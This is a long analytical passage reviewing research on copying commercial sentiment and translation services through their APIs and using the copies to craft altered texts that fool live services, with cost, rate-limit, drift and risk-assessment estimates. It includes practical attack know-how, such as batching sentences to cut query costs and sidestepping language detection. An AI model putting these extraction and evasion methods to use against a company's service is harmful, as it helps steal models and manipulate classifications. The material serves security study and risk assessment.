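Rounding the scores is a milder measure. Google's face service describes the likelihood of each emotion with one of five phrases, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Liang and colleagues imitated this by replacing each score from Amazon's and Face++'s face services with the midpoint of an interval, so that anything from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6. The copies' fidelity to Amazon's service fell on all four collections of photographs, by 1.7 points on average and 2.8 at most. For Face++, it rose slightly on two collections and fell slightly on the other two.

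The rounding test did not include sentiment services, but rounding is unlikely to protect them much better. The scores in Google's sample sentiment responses have one decimal place, which allows 21 values. After conversion to probabilities, these values are 0.05 apart, a much smaller gap than the 0.2 in Liang and colleagues' example.

### Why noise hurts customers more than copiers

Another defence is to add random noise to the scores before returning them. Strong enough noise can also change the label by pushing a lower score above the highest one. Both studies of hard labels also tested noise. The table shows how many points of accuracy customers and copiers lost at the highest noise level, compared with no noise.

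| Study | Test texts and victim | Lost by the service's customers | Lost by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Trustpilot, BERT | 22.3 | 2.6 |
| He and colleagues | Yelp, BERT | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Film reviews, BERT | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Film reviews, RoBERTa | 8.7 | 1.4 |

On Trustpilot, the noise reduced the victim model's accuracy to 63.2%, while its surrogate scored 82.7%. Weaker noise had little effect on either model. At the middle noise level in He and colleagues' experiments, the Trustpilot and Yelp victim models each lost 0.1 points, and their surrogates lost 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively.

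Customers suffer more because they use each answer singly, with all its noise, whereas the surrogate learns from thousands of answers whose noise largely cancels out. The loss function shows why. If vₖ is the service's true score for class k, nₖ is noise that averages zero and sₖ is the surrogate's score, then the average loss on a text is

E[−Σₖ (vₖ + nₖ) log sₖ] = −Σₖ vₖ log sₖ

This is the loss without noise. The surrogate is therefore still aiming at the true scores and merely needs more examples to get there.

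Suppose that a service's true scores for a review are 0.8 positive and 0.2 negative, and that it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. The noise reverses the lead of 0.6 about 20% of the time, and a customer who sends that review then gets the wrong label. Now suppose that the surrogate treats 25 similar reviews alike, so that it in effect learns from their average scores. The noise in the average is a fifth as large and reverses the lead only about once in 90,000 cases.

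Xu and colleagues also tested a gentler version, in which the service redraws any noise that would change the label, so customers keep the original accuracy. At the highest noise level, surrogates lost about a point on film reviews and 0.3 to 3.4 points on financial texts, roughly as much as with hard labels. Customers who rely on the scores would still receive noisy ones, so a company that wanted this much protection might as well return only labels.

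### What the answers cost in 2026

Copying the Trustpilot victim model took about 22,000 queries, and copying the Yelp victim model took 520,000. Budgets of 25,000 and 500,000 queries are therefore useful round figures for estimating what an attack on a live service would cost.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists 5,000 free units a month, as in Krishna and colleagues' estimate, then a rate of $1.00, with lower rates above a million units. The $1.00 must be for a thousand units of 1,000 characters each, because only that reading matches the laboratory studies' figures, so Google's basic price seems not to have changed.

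Amazon's units are 100 characters long and cost $0.0001 each, according to AWS's *Amazon Comprehend*. Every request counts as at least three units, and customers get 50,000 free units a month in their first year. The table gives the cost of each budget for a new customer who sends everything within one month.

| Length of each text | Google, 25,000 | Google, 500,000 | Amazon, 25,000 | Amazon, 500,000 |
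|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 characters | $20 | $495 | $2.50 | $145 |
| 550 characters | $20 | $495 | $10 | $295 |
| 1,500 characters | $45 | $995 | $32.50 | $745 |

At the IBM rate that He and colleagues used in 2021, the two budgets would cost $75 and $1,500. A small company could afford even the most expensive of these attacks.

Google's service returns a score for each sentence as well as for the whole text, which may make the attack cheaper still. An attacker who needs labels for short sentences could put eight sentences of about 120 characters into one request and pay for a single unit. The smaller budget would then need 3,125 requests, which is within the free allowance, and the larger one 62,500, for $57.50. However, neighbouring sentences might affect one another's scores, so an attacker would want to compare a few hundred scores with those for the same sentences sent alone.

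### How long the queries take

Google Cloud allows 600 requests a minute and 800,000 a day, and each text needs its own request, according to Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment*. At that rate, an attack using 25,000 texts would take about 42 minutes, and one using 500,000 would take about 14 hours. Neither would reach the daily limit.

Amazon accepts up to 25 texts in one real-time request, so the two budgets come to 1,000 and 20,000 requests. AWS's *Guidelines and quotas* gives no fixed speed limit for these requests, and Amazon handles more of a customer's requests as capacity becomes available. At one full request a second, the attacks would take about 17 minutes and 5.5 hours. A customer who doesn't need immediate answers can also submit up to a million texts of up to 5 kilobytes each as a single job, which would be enough for either budget.

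These limits seem designed to share out computing capacity, and they are far looser than the 1,000 queries a day that DatumBox allowed at the time of the earliest live attack. At that rate, one account would have needed 25 days to submit 25,000 texts and more than 16 months to submit 500,000.

Cloud companies also limit copying by contract, commonly forbidding customers to use a service's answers to build a competing product. The service can still return answers to a customer who breaks this rule, but the company then has grounds to close the account or sue. The rule is therefore a stronger deterrent to a business that would sell the surrogate openly than to someone who would use it in private.

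### Whether services have blocked such use

None of the studies that copied live text services reports a company refusing queries because they looked like an extraction attack. Liang and colleagues could not identify specific defences on the services they tested and suspected that most had none.

The strongest evidence on query limits comes from *HAPI*, in which Chen, Jin and colleagues recorded how commercial models changed between 2020 and 2022, without trying to copy them. Each year, they had Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Baidu classify the same four collections of reviews, two in English and two in Chinese, with about 120,000 texts per service. To the companies, the traffic would have looked much like an extraction attack with a large budget, and all three services answered the queries every year.

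The lack of reported blocking is weaker evidence than a test would be, because researchers may not mention a suspended account and a company could watch for attacks without telling anyone. To test this, someone would have to send increasingly suspicious queries to a live service, preferably with the company's permission, and record when the service reacted.

Services sometimes reject inputs that look wrong. Liang and colleagues note that commercial image services reject pictures made of random noise, which rules out some laboratory attacks. A text service could similarly reject Krishna and colleagues' strings of random words. Google's service returns an error for languages it doesn't support, and detects the language if the customer doesn't specify one. An attacker could avoid relying on this detection by declaring the text to be English, or by using real reviews, which make better queries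 anyway.

### How often the answers change

Chen and colleagues queried the sentiment services in March 2020, February 2021 and May 2022. They reduced every answer to positive or negative and compared each service's labels for the same texts across the three dates. Google's labels showed 100.0% agreement on all four collections, and so did Baidu's. Some of Amazon's labels changed on every collection. Stable labels were not necessarily accurate, since Baidu's service was only 51.6% accurate on English film reviews each time.

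| Collection | Amazon's accuracy, 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Average share of matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 79.1% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 86.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 95.7% |
| Waimai (Chinese) | 82.4% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 94.2% |
| Shop (Chinese) | 89.0% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.9% |

The last column averages over all three pairs of years, so it doesn't show when the change happened. Liang and colleagues separated the years for IMDB and found that 83.2% of Amazon's labels matched between 2020 and 2021, and 99.4% between 2021 and 2022. Nearly all the change came in the first interval, which suggests that Amazon replaced or retrained its model between March 2020 and February 2021.

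Accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell by only 1.1 points while 16.8% of the labels changed, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the change. About 4,200 of the 25,000 reviews received a different label. With two labels, every change either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so the small fall in accuracy means that roughly 1,970 of these labels became right and 2,230 became wrong.

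Confidence scores can change even when the label does not. On IMDB reviews whose label stayed the same, Amazon's confidence moved by an average of 7.8 points between the dates compared. Chen and colleagues give the example of a customer who accepts answers above 90% confidence and sends the rest to a person. After such a shift, the customer would have to choose a new threshold, and a surrogate that had learned the old confidence scores would also be out of date.

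### What an update does to an old copy

These figures put limits on how far an old copy can drift from an updated service. Let f be the copy's fidelity to the version it was trained on, and d the share of test texts whose label the update changed. On the other texts, the copy matches the service exactly as often as before. In the worst case, the copy had matched the old label on every changed text. It now matches none of them, because the new labels are different, and its fidelity falls by d. In the best case, the copy had been wrong about the old label on every changed text and the update happens to bring the service into line with it. Therefore

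f − d ≤ new fidelity ≤ f + d

and the result obviously can't be above 100% or below 0.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues measured a fidelity of 84.3% for a copy of Amazon's service on IMDB reviews. They used four labels, so applying earlier updates to their figure is only an illustration. An update like the one between 2020 and 2021 (d = 16.8%) would leave the copy's fidelity between 67.5% and 100%, and one like the change between 2021 and 2022 (d = 0.6%) would leave it between 83.7% and 84.9%.

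The wide range for the larger update can be narrowed by asking which texts changed. With two classes, if a is the share of all test texts on which the copy matched the old label and the update then changed it,

new fidelity = f + d − 2a

If the copy had matched the old labels of the changed texts as often as those of the others, the share of all texts on which it lost its match (a) would be 0.843 × 0.168, or 14.2%, and fidelity would fall to 72.8%. But updates probably change the labels of mostly borderline texts, on which the copy was already less faithful. If it had matched only half of the changed texts, it would gain as many matches as it lost, and fidelity would stay at 84.3%. The real figure would probably be between 72.8% and 84.3%. With more than two classes, fidelity would be slightly lower, because a changed label can differ from both the old label and the copy's.

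An attacker can check for drift cheaply by resending some of the old texts. A sample of 400 would estimate a d of 16.8% to within about four points, and it would fit within Google's free monthly allowance. If the service has changed a lot, the attacker can collect new answers for the same price as the first time. Frequent updates therefore impose a small recurring cost on someone who needs a faithful copy, but they don't hinder a competitor who wanted an accurate classifier, because the copy stays as accurate as when it was trained.

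An update during an attack would cause more trouble, because the surrogate would learn from a mixture of two models. This is unlikely at 2026 speeds, since an attacker can collect half a million answers in less than a day. It was more likely when a daily limit stretched collection over weeks.

### Whether services became harder to copy

Liang and colleagues also used the HAPI records to test whether newer versions of a service are harder to copy than older ones. They trained a separate surrogate on each year's answers and tested it against the same year's service. For sentiment, the records were sufficient only for Amazon and IMDB reviews. Fidelity was 2.43 points lower in 2021 than in 2020, and another 0.20 points lower in 2022.

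They did not consider the decline statistically significant or see it as a sign of new defences. The data were also limited. HAPI contains only the winning label's score, so Liang and colleagues divided the remainder equally among the other classes. With three classes and a winning score of 0.90, each of the others received 0.05. They included "mixed" as the third class, but the records never give it as an answer, so the surrogates could not learn from those scores how Amazon's service uses that label.

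An update to Microsoft's face service seems to have made it easier to copy. Between 2020 and 2021, the service's accuracy on one collection of photographs rose by 3 points, and the surrogate's fidelity rose by 5.9 points. Amazon's sentiment service became slightly less accurate on IMDB reviews and slightly harder to copy. Both results fit Oliynyk and colleagues' finding that surrogates reproduce correct labels more reliably than mistakes. If that is the reason, a company that makes its model more accurate will also tend to make it easier to copy faithfully, even if the model's security stays the same.

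### Retired services and unseen replacements

A company can also end a service. Microsoft removed emotion recognition from its face service to prevent misuse such as stereotyping and discrimination, so Liang and colleagues had no results for one of their collections. Google and Amazon still sell sentiment analysis in 2026.

A service can keep its name and output format when the model behind it changes. Someone who receives four scores from Amazon cannot tell whether they come from a small classifier or a large language model. Chen and colleagues' sentiment records end in May 2022, and the live attacks on sentiment services date from 2023 or earlier. If a company has since rebuilt its service on a large language model, the fidelity figures from those attacks were measured on a product that no longer exists, although an attacker would follow the same procedure.

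The public HAPI records contain both the texts and the companies' old outputs, so resending the texts would be an inexpensive way to measure how much the services have changed. At 1,500 characters per review, resending all 25,000 IMDB reviews would cost about $45 at Google and $32.50 at Amazon. The share of changed labels would give d for the years since 2022. It would not identify the new model, but a value near zero would make the older evidence much more relevant to the current service, and a large value would be a good reason to repeat the attacks.

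## Using a copy of one model to fool another company's service

Someone who wants to fool a sentiment service can use a local model, whose parameters they can inspect, to prepare altered texts and then send those texts to the service. How often this works depends on where the local model came from. Papers use "transfer" for three different arrangements, which the table lists separately.

| The local model learned from | The texts go to | Main evidence |
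|---|---|---|
| The victim's own answers | The same victim | Simulated text classifiers and live translation services |
| Human labels on public texts | A live service | Live sentiment services, in 2019 and 2026 |
| Company A's answers | Company B's service | No direct test known |

The middle row involves no copying. Only the last row shows cross-service transfer, and rates from the other two are a poor substitute for it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) notes that textual attacks still succeed drastically less often on models whose architecture and data differ from those the attacker used to prepare them.

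### A surrogate against its own victim

He and colleagues trained surrogates of four simulated victims, used each surrogate's gradients to alter texts, and counted how many of those texts the victim mislabelled. For the surrogates in the table, they used as many queries as the victim had training texts.

| Victim's task | Victim's errors on unaltered texts | Transfer rate, gradient-based attack | Transfer rate, three comparison attacks | Gradient-based attack, hard labels only |
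|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 14.5% | 48.6% | 18.4–27.5% | 40.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.4% | 35.5% | 16.3–18.5% | 21.6% |
| News topics | 5.5% | 47.5% | 16.1–25.6% | 33.0% |
| Blog topics | 2.9% | 64.9% | 34.7–52.9% | 51.4% |

Only the Trustpilot and Yelp victim models classified sentiment, and the transfer rates for those two were between a third and a half. The highest rate came from a model that sorted blog posts into ten topics, where a small disturbance could lead to any of nine wrong answers. Some of the sentiment misclassifications may be errors the models would have made anyway, especially on Trustpilot, where the weakest comparison attack did only four points better than sending the reviews unaltered.

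He and colleagues present the comparison attacks, which work without gradients, as black-box attacks, meaning attacks that don't look inside a model. These attacks probably still ran on the surrogate, because their rates changed with the number of queries used to train it. On blog posts, one rate rose from 34.7% to 64.4% when the surrogate had five times as many training queries. An attack that ignored the surrogate would have had the same rate both times. If they did run on the surrogate, the table shows the advantage of one way of altering texts over three others, not how an attacker would fare without a surrogate. To measure the advantage of having a copy, the experiment would have needed a local model that wasn't trained on the victim's answers.

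With five times the query budget, the gradient-based attack's rate rose from 35.5% to 43.3% on Yelp but fell from 48.6% to 47.3% on Trustpilot.

Returning only hard labels reduced the sentiment surrogates' accuracy by less than a point, but it lowered the transfer rate by 8 points on Trustpilot and 14 on Yelp. Scores indicate how close each text lies to the victim's decision boundary, which helps a surrogate only a little in classifying ordinary reviews but a good deal in finding alterations that push a review across that boundary. A company that withholds its scores therefore gains more protection against manipulation than against a competitor who wants a cheap classifier. When He and colleagues sharpened the scores towards 0 and 1 instead of removing them, the effect varied by dataset. The transfer rate on Yelp was 20.6%, slightly lower than with labels alone, while on Trustpilot it was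 50.9%, slightly higher than with no defence.

Adding strong random noise to the scores appeared to work better still, reducing the rates to 28.3% on Trustpilot and 16.6% on Yelp. But with that much noise, the Trustpilot victim mislabelled 36.8% of ordinary reviews, and it would be unlikely to do better on reviews designed to fool it. So He and colleagues probably built the surrogate from noisy answers, then tested its texts on the victim without the noise. In that case, the low rates would show that noise makes the surrogate less useful for attacks, but not that customers of the noisy service got fewer wrong answers.

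### The same attack on live translation

*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* comes closest to providing matched laboratory and live results. Wallace, Stern and Song trained copies of the English-to-German systems of Google, Bing and Systran on about 4.5 million sentences and tested two kinds of attack with 200 sentences each.

One attack changed about a tenth of a sentence so that a particular word in the translation would turn into its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77% to 88% of the sentences. Of those, 22% also worked on Google's live system, 12% on Bing's and 23% on Systran's. The other attack produced gibberish that a system would still translate into a chosen sentence. Such inputs aren't adversarial texts in the usual sense, because a human reader wouldn't mistake them for the original, but they are the only kind with a laboratory counterpart.

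| Setting | Local model | Transfer rate for gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated victim | Copy of the victim | 38% |
| Simulated victim | Separate model, trained on the other half of the data | 11.5% |
| Google, live | Copy of Google's system | 17.5% |
| Google, live | Separate model, trained on public translations | 8.8% |
| Bing, live | Copy of Bing's system | 14.5% |
| Systran, live | Copy of Systran's system | 11.0% |

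Wallace and colleagues don't say which attack produced the 8.8%, but they describe it as about half the copy's rate, which fits the gibberish attack.

In the laboratory simulation, using a copy instead of a separate model more than tripled the rate, a gain of about 26 points. On Google's live system, it doubled the rate, a gain of about 9 points. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the live setting. The simulation used a different language direction and different texts, and its copy had the same architecture, training settings and source sentences as the victim, the most favourable conditions an attacker could have. The live figures are also rough. The 17.5% rate is based on about 176 inputs that succeeded on the copy of Google's system, so its margin of error is nearly six points.

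Attacks did not always transfer more often from copies whose output was closer to the original's. Wallace and colleagues compared each copy's translations with those of its original, using a 100-point measure of overlapping wording. Systran's copy was the closest at 69.0 and Google's the furthest at 65.6, yet the gibberish made on Google's copy transferred more often. With only three systems, this could easily be chance, though He and colleagues found a similar mismatch with news classifiers.

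Attacks built to work on any input did much better than attacks tailored to one sentence. Wallace and colleagues used a copy to find a single phrase that made Bing's system drop both the phrase and whatever followed it in 76 of 100 test sentences. Attacks that must work on many inputs are more likely to carry over to another model, perhaps because they can't rely on the quirks of one input.

### Local models trained on public reviews

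Instead of copying a service, an attacker can train a local model on reviews that people have already labelled. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, did this with a logistic regression and two small neural networks, none of which had any pretraining beyond a public table of word representations. They altered IMDB film reviews to fool these local models, then sent the altered reviews to four companies' sentiment services. They also attacked each service directly, using its answers to guide the alterations.

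| Service | Errors on unaltered reviews | Success with texts made on local models | Success when querying the service itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.7% | 15.1–27.4% | 70.1% |
| IBM | 10.4% | 14.5–27.3% | 97.1% |
| Microsoft | 10.4% | 24.8–31.4% | 100% |
| Amazon | 24.7% | 19.0–25.1% | 100% |

Direct querying was several times as effective as transfer on every service. Someone who can query a service freely therefore has little need for any local model. A surrogate is attractive only when the service charges too much, limits queries or monitors for suspicious ones.

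The transfer rates may also overstate how well the attacks worked. Li and colleagues don't say whether they left out reviews that a service had mislabelled before any alteration. If they did, attacks made with the local models fooled the services on roughly a fifth of the remaining reviews. If they didn't, the results for Amazon are no evidence of transfer, because its service mislabelled 24.7% of the unaltered reviews, and the lowest figure for Google is barely above its normal error rate. The results for Microsoft are the clearest evidence of transfer, since attacks made with each of the three local models at least doubled its service's normal error rate.

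The local model's accuracy did not predict how well attacks using it would fool the services. On IMDB, attacks using the most accurate of the three models fooled the four services 26.6% of the time on average, compared with 18.4% for the logistic regression, the least accurate. On a collection of short film-review sentences, the same model was again the most accurate, but the order reversed, with 20.2% for that model and 30.8% for the logistic regression.

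In a test with 297 participants, people gave 94.9% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. When Li and colleagues ran texts from the direct attacks through a spelling checker before sending them to the services, the success rate fell to between 20.8% and 32.2%. They didn't try this on the texts made on local models. They reported their findings to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in the next version. The services may have changed several times since.

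### Ten tries instead of one

A newer paper, *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), reports far higher success. Its method combines four local classifiers, two of them pretrained language models, and alters texts to lower the group's confidence in the right label. It weights the four models in several ways to produce varied versions of each text, then keeps the ten that seem most likely to transfer. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested it with 100 Yelp reviews on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, and with 500 on a simulated BERT victim, using the same four local models in both cases.

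| Method | Attempts allowed per review | Simulated BERT | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 93.0% | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Two earlier transfer methods | 10 | 27.5–42.7% | 16.5–18.6% | 9.8–18.6% |
| Four methods that query the victim | 100 | 31.7–45.9% | 17.5–37.1% | 55.4–59.8% |

These are not transfer rates for single texts, since a review counts as a success if any of its ten versions fools the service. Suppose that each version had the same chance p of working, independently of the others. The share of reviews with at least one success would be

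1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and a p of only 13% would be enough to produce the 75.3% on Google. In practice, some reviews are easy to flip in any version and others in none, so the true rate for a single version is probably higher than that. It could still be lower than the rates in the 2019 study, where each text got one attempt. The ten tries also require some way of finding out which version worked, so the attacker either sends a few queries to the service or posts all ten.

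The earlier transfer methods also had ten tries, however, so the improvement over them is real. On Google, the new method succeeded about four times as often as the better of them. The percentages fit 73 successes out of 97 reviews on Google and 59 out of 92 on Alibaba, presumably because the services had already mislabelled the other reviews. These samples are small, so each percentage has a margin of error of nine or ten points.

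This is the best comparison of laboratory and live transfer for sentiment, because the local models and the type of review stayed the same. Success fell by 18 points on Google and 29 on Alibaba. The two older transfer methods also did worse on both services. A likely reason for the drop on Alibaba is that the local models resembled the simulated victim, which had learned from the same collection of reviews, more than they resembled Alibaba's model. It is less likely that commercial services are harder to fool in general, because all four query-based methods, which use the victim's answers, did better on Alibaba than on the simulated victim.

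The new method also did better with ten tries than the query-based ones did with a hundred, which seems to contradict the finding that direct querying is far stronger. Li and colleagues reported no query limit, and their direct attack succeeded on 70.1% of film reviews at Google. When Liu and colleagues allowed the same attack 100 queries per review, it succeeded on 17.5%. The reviews and dates differ too, but the query limit is a plausible reason for much of the gap. If so, direct querying is a better choice than transfer only for an attacker who can make many queries.

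Liu and colleagues limited how much of a review the method could change but reported no test with human readers, so it is less clear than in the 2019 study how many of the successful texts kept their meaning. In some of their published examples, the method replaces a word of praise with a much weaker one. A service that then rates the review less favourably may be classifying the new text correctly.

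Liu and colleagues also tried the method on language models. It fooled GPT-3.5 and two small open models on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews. All three are old by 2026 standards, so this is weak evidence about newer models. Still, a company that has rebuilt its sentiment service on a language model can't assume the change alone removed the problem.

### When the attacker has no feedback at all

*Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) tests a stricter condition, in which the attacker sends nothing to the victim model before the attack, trains the local model on a different dataset for the same task, and gets one attempt per text. The victims were simulated and none classified sentiment, but the conditions are closer to those facing an attacker who knows only what a service is for.

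The results depended almost entirely on the task. The attempts succeeded 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on two collections of messages with sensitive information, but only 0.7% and 5.1% of the time on two collections of spam. Methods that query the victim did even worse when limited to ten queries. The spam detectors were at least 98% accurate, but one of the sensitive-information detectors was nearly as accurate, at 97.4%, so the victim's accuracy doesn't explain the difference. The spam messages were much longer, averaging about 310 words compared with fewer than 30 for the others, and may contain many separate signs of spam.

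Na and colleagues generate a new second half for each text, a much bigger change than altering a few words. In a small check with four people, their labelling accuracy fell only from 84% to 82% on one of the sensitive-information collections, so most of the successes there were probably genuine. A transfer rate measured on another kind of text classifier could be wrong for sentiment by a factor of ten or more.

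### From one company's service to another's

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a surrogate on one company's sentiment service and tests the surrogate's adversarial texts on another's. Wallace and colleagues had copies of three competing translation systems and could have tested each copy's adversarial texts on the other two systems, but they published transfer rates only from each copy to its own original. Any estimate of transfer between services therefore has to be based on how similar the services are.

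Commercial sentiment services share a fair number of their mistakes on ordinary texts. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, used the HAPI records of Google's, Amazon's and Baidu's answers to find the texts that all three services mislabelled. The three mislabelled the same 2.1% of Yelp reviews, compared with about 0.2% expected if their mistakes were independent. For film reviews the figures were 4.3% and 1.4%, and the excess was larger still on the two Chinese collections. Toups and colleagues doubt that the shared failures are simply harder texts, since people don't have much trouble labelling them.

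These figures also limit how often Google's and Amazon's labels can differ. If a and b are the two services' error rates and c is the share of texts that both mislabel, then with two classes

agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c

The value of c is at least the share of records that all three services got wrong, and at most the error rate of the more accurate service. Toups and colleagues list the error rates without naming the services, but the accuracies that Chen and colleagues published for the same records show which rate belongs to which service.

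| Reviews | Google's errors | Amazon's errors | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, possible range | Agreement, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6% | 21.9% | 3.0% | 4.3–13.6% | 73–92% |
| Yelp | 4.3% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 2.1–4.3% | 89–93% |

A perfect copy of Google's service would thus have matched Amazon's labels on at least 89% of Yelp reviews. Liang and colleagues trained a surrogate on Amazon's own answers and got a fidelity of 90.9%, although they counted four labels instead of two. An attacker who copies the wrong company's service may therefore predict labels on clear-cut reviews almost as well as one who copies the right one. For film reviews, the range of possible agreement is too wide to tell, but computing the agreement directly from the HAPI records could narrow it.

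Shared errors also seem to last longer than those of a single service. Toups and colleagues studied cases in which a sentiment, speech or facial expression service became more accurate from one year to the next. The other two services had also failed on 27% of the items the improving service originally got wrong, but on only 10% of the ones it corrected. When Amazon's service improved on one collection of Chinese texts, none of its 303 corrections were on texts that both competitors had mislabelled. If the same holds for altered texts, one that fools several services should be more likely to keep working after an update than one that exploits a weakness of a single service.

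Sentiment models have to rely on much the same words, which is another reason to expect transfer. In negative reviews, Li and colleagues' method mostly selected plainly negative words for alteration, such as "awful" and "worst", which any sentiment model is likely to weigh heavily. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes short phrases that were made to mislead one small film-review classifier and also misled others. The phrases reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 to 51 points, and that of a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews by 18 to 34 points. Both tests used only film reviews and simulated victims, and the size of the drop varied widely with the phrase.

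### Reasons to expect less

Translation systems also learn from similar data and have to respond to the same words, but attacks on one seldom carried over to another in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers prepared attacks on each of eight public systems and tried them on the other seven, for a total of 56 pairs. They counted an attack as successful if it damaged the translation more than it changed the meaning of the original sentence. All eight sets of attacks succeeded on the system used to prepare them. When the attacker had human translations to aim at, 16 of the 56 transfers succeeded, and without them only 2 did. Every set lowered the quality of every system's translations to some degree, but usually by too little to outweigh the change in the original's meaning. In some pairs, the two systems also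 translated into different languages, a difference that doesn't apply to Google's and Amazon's sentiment services.

Attacks prepared on several systems transferred better than attacks prepared on one. Merkhofer and colleagues attacked each of eight systems using the other seven, and succeeded against seven of the eight with human translations and four without. An attacker with surrogates of both Google's and IBM's services might therefore do better against Amazon's than an attacker with only one of them. SEP-Attack, which used four local models, also suggests that using several surrogates helps.

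Sentiment services also differ in the labels they can return. A negative review that an attacker has altered until Google scores it as positive may come back from Amazon as "mixed" or "neutral". Either label would be enough for a competitor who wants to embarrass Amazon, but not for a seller who needs the review to count as positive. According to the 2019 survey, attacks aiming at any wrong answer transfer much better than attacks aiming at a particular one. With only two classes, these two kinds of attack are the same, so transfer rates from two-class experiments will probably overstate the seller's chances on a service with four. Differences in tokenizers and architecture, which lowered transfer between simulated classifiers, would reduce those chances further.

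There is also a limit on what the copying itself can contribute. Let r be the share of altered texts that fool company A, whose service the attacker copied. Let u be the share of those texts that also fool company B, and w the share of the remaining texts that fool B. The success rate against B is then

ru + (1 − r)w

Suppose that 20% of the texts fool A (r), which is close to the better live results for translation, and that 10% of the rest fool B (w). If half of the texts that fool A also fool B, the rate against B is 18%. If all of them do, it is 28%. In Li and colleagues' tests, texts crafted using local models trained on public reviews fooled live services at rates between 15% and 31%, without any copying. Unless a surrogate of A fools A much more often than the translation copies fooled the services they imitated, it has little room to do better against B than a local model trained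 on public reviews.

To separate these effects directly, an experimenter would need to train three local models of the same design on the same reviews, one with Google's answers, one with Amazon's and one with human labels. The experimenter would then alter texts to fool each model and send them to both services, along with the unaltered originals. Cross-service transfer would help an attacker only if the model trained on Google's answers fooled Amazon more often than the model trained on human labels did. With about 300 reviews per model, the experiment could reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one. Each service would receive about 1,200 texts, which would fit within Google's free monthly allowance at 1,500 characters per review.

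## What laboratory and live differences mean for risk assessment

Companies that sell a sentiment service, or rely on one, have to judge the risk of copying before anyone has run such experiments. A common way to do this is to break down the expected yearly loss:

expected loss = A × S × C

A is the number of attempts expected in a year, S is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the live service, and C is the cost of each success. If attempts are rare, A is close to the chance of at least one attempt that year.

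Laboratory studies of copying provide evidence only about S, and only for a simulated victim. A depends on who would want a copy, and C depends on what the company would lose. Success means something different for each kind of harm, so each harm needs its own estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a sentiment service to online shops, which use it to sort customer reviews. A competitor might train a rival product on the service's outputs. Someone else might want a faithful copy to predict the service's labels offline, and sellers might alter reviews to change how the service classifies them. The attempts and costs in the table are invented, and a real company would use its own estimates.

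| Harm | Attempts per year (assumed) | Chance of success | Cost of each success (assumed) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival product | 0.05 | 83% | $400,000 | $16,700 |
| Faithful copy | 0.05 | 50% | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Altered reviews | 10,000 | 20% (assumed) | $5 | $10,000 |

The table counts a rival product as a success if the surrogate is at least as accurate as the service. Xu and colleagues achieved this in all four of their tests on Google and IBM. Four successes don't justify an estimate of 100%, so the table uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure and here gives 5/6. The rule assumes independent trials, but these tests were not fully independent because they reused services and texts.

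For the faithful copy, success means a fidelity of at least 90%. Two of Liang and colleagues' four main results on live sentiment services met this standard, so the same rule gives an estimate of 3/6. None of the four reached 95%, so a 95% threshold would lower the estimate to 1/6 and make the expected loss about $800. The company therefore has to decide how faithful a copy must be to cause harm before it can use the evidence.

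The figure for altered reviews is an assumption because nobody has published a test of how often a copy of a live sentiment service helps fool the original. The closest results from live services are success rates of 11% to 23% for copies of translation systems and 15% to 31% for local models trained on public reviews. The estimate should count only reviews that the service would otherwise have classified correctly.

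Using laboratory figures instead would change the company's priorities. The simulated Trustpilot victim in He and colleagues' study mislabelled 48.6% of the altered reviews. At that rate, the expected loss from altered reviews would be $24,300, and manipulation would seem a bigger problem than the rival product. The estimate for the rival product would stay the same, because Xu and colleagues' surrogates also outperformed their simulated victims in all four tests.

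The most uncertain number for the rival product is the chance of an attempt. The expected loss would be $3,300 if that chance were 1% instead of 5%, and $66,700 if it were 20%. More research on copying would barely narrow that range, since the chance of success is already high. But for altered reviews, the chance of success is a large part of the uncertainty, and the company could measure it on its own service.

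### When a simulation overstates the risk

A simulation overstates the risk when it gives the attacker advantages that a real attacker would lack, and the size of the overstatement depends on the harm. In He and colleagues' news experiments, using a different base model for the copy than for the victim barely affected the copy's accuracy, but adversarial examples made with the copy fooled the victim much less often. An assessor who can't tell which base model a service uses should therefore lower the laboratory estimate of the risk that a copy will be used to manipulate the service, but hardly change the estimate of the risk that it will be sold as a rival product.

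Matching the queries to the test data matters most for a faithful copy. When the queries and test reviews came from different collections, fidelity to Amazon's service fell by 10 to 16 points, although fidelity to Microsoft's fell by less than two. This mismatch is less of a problem for a competitor, because it can send the service the kind of text its own customers write.

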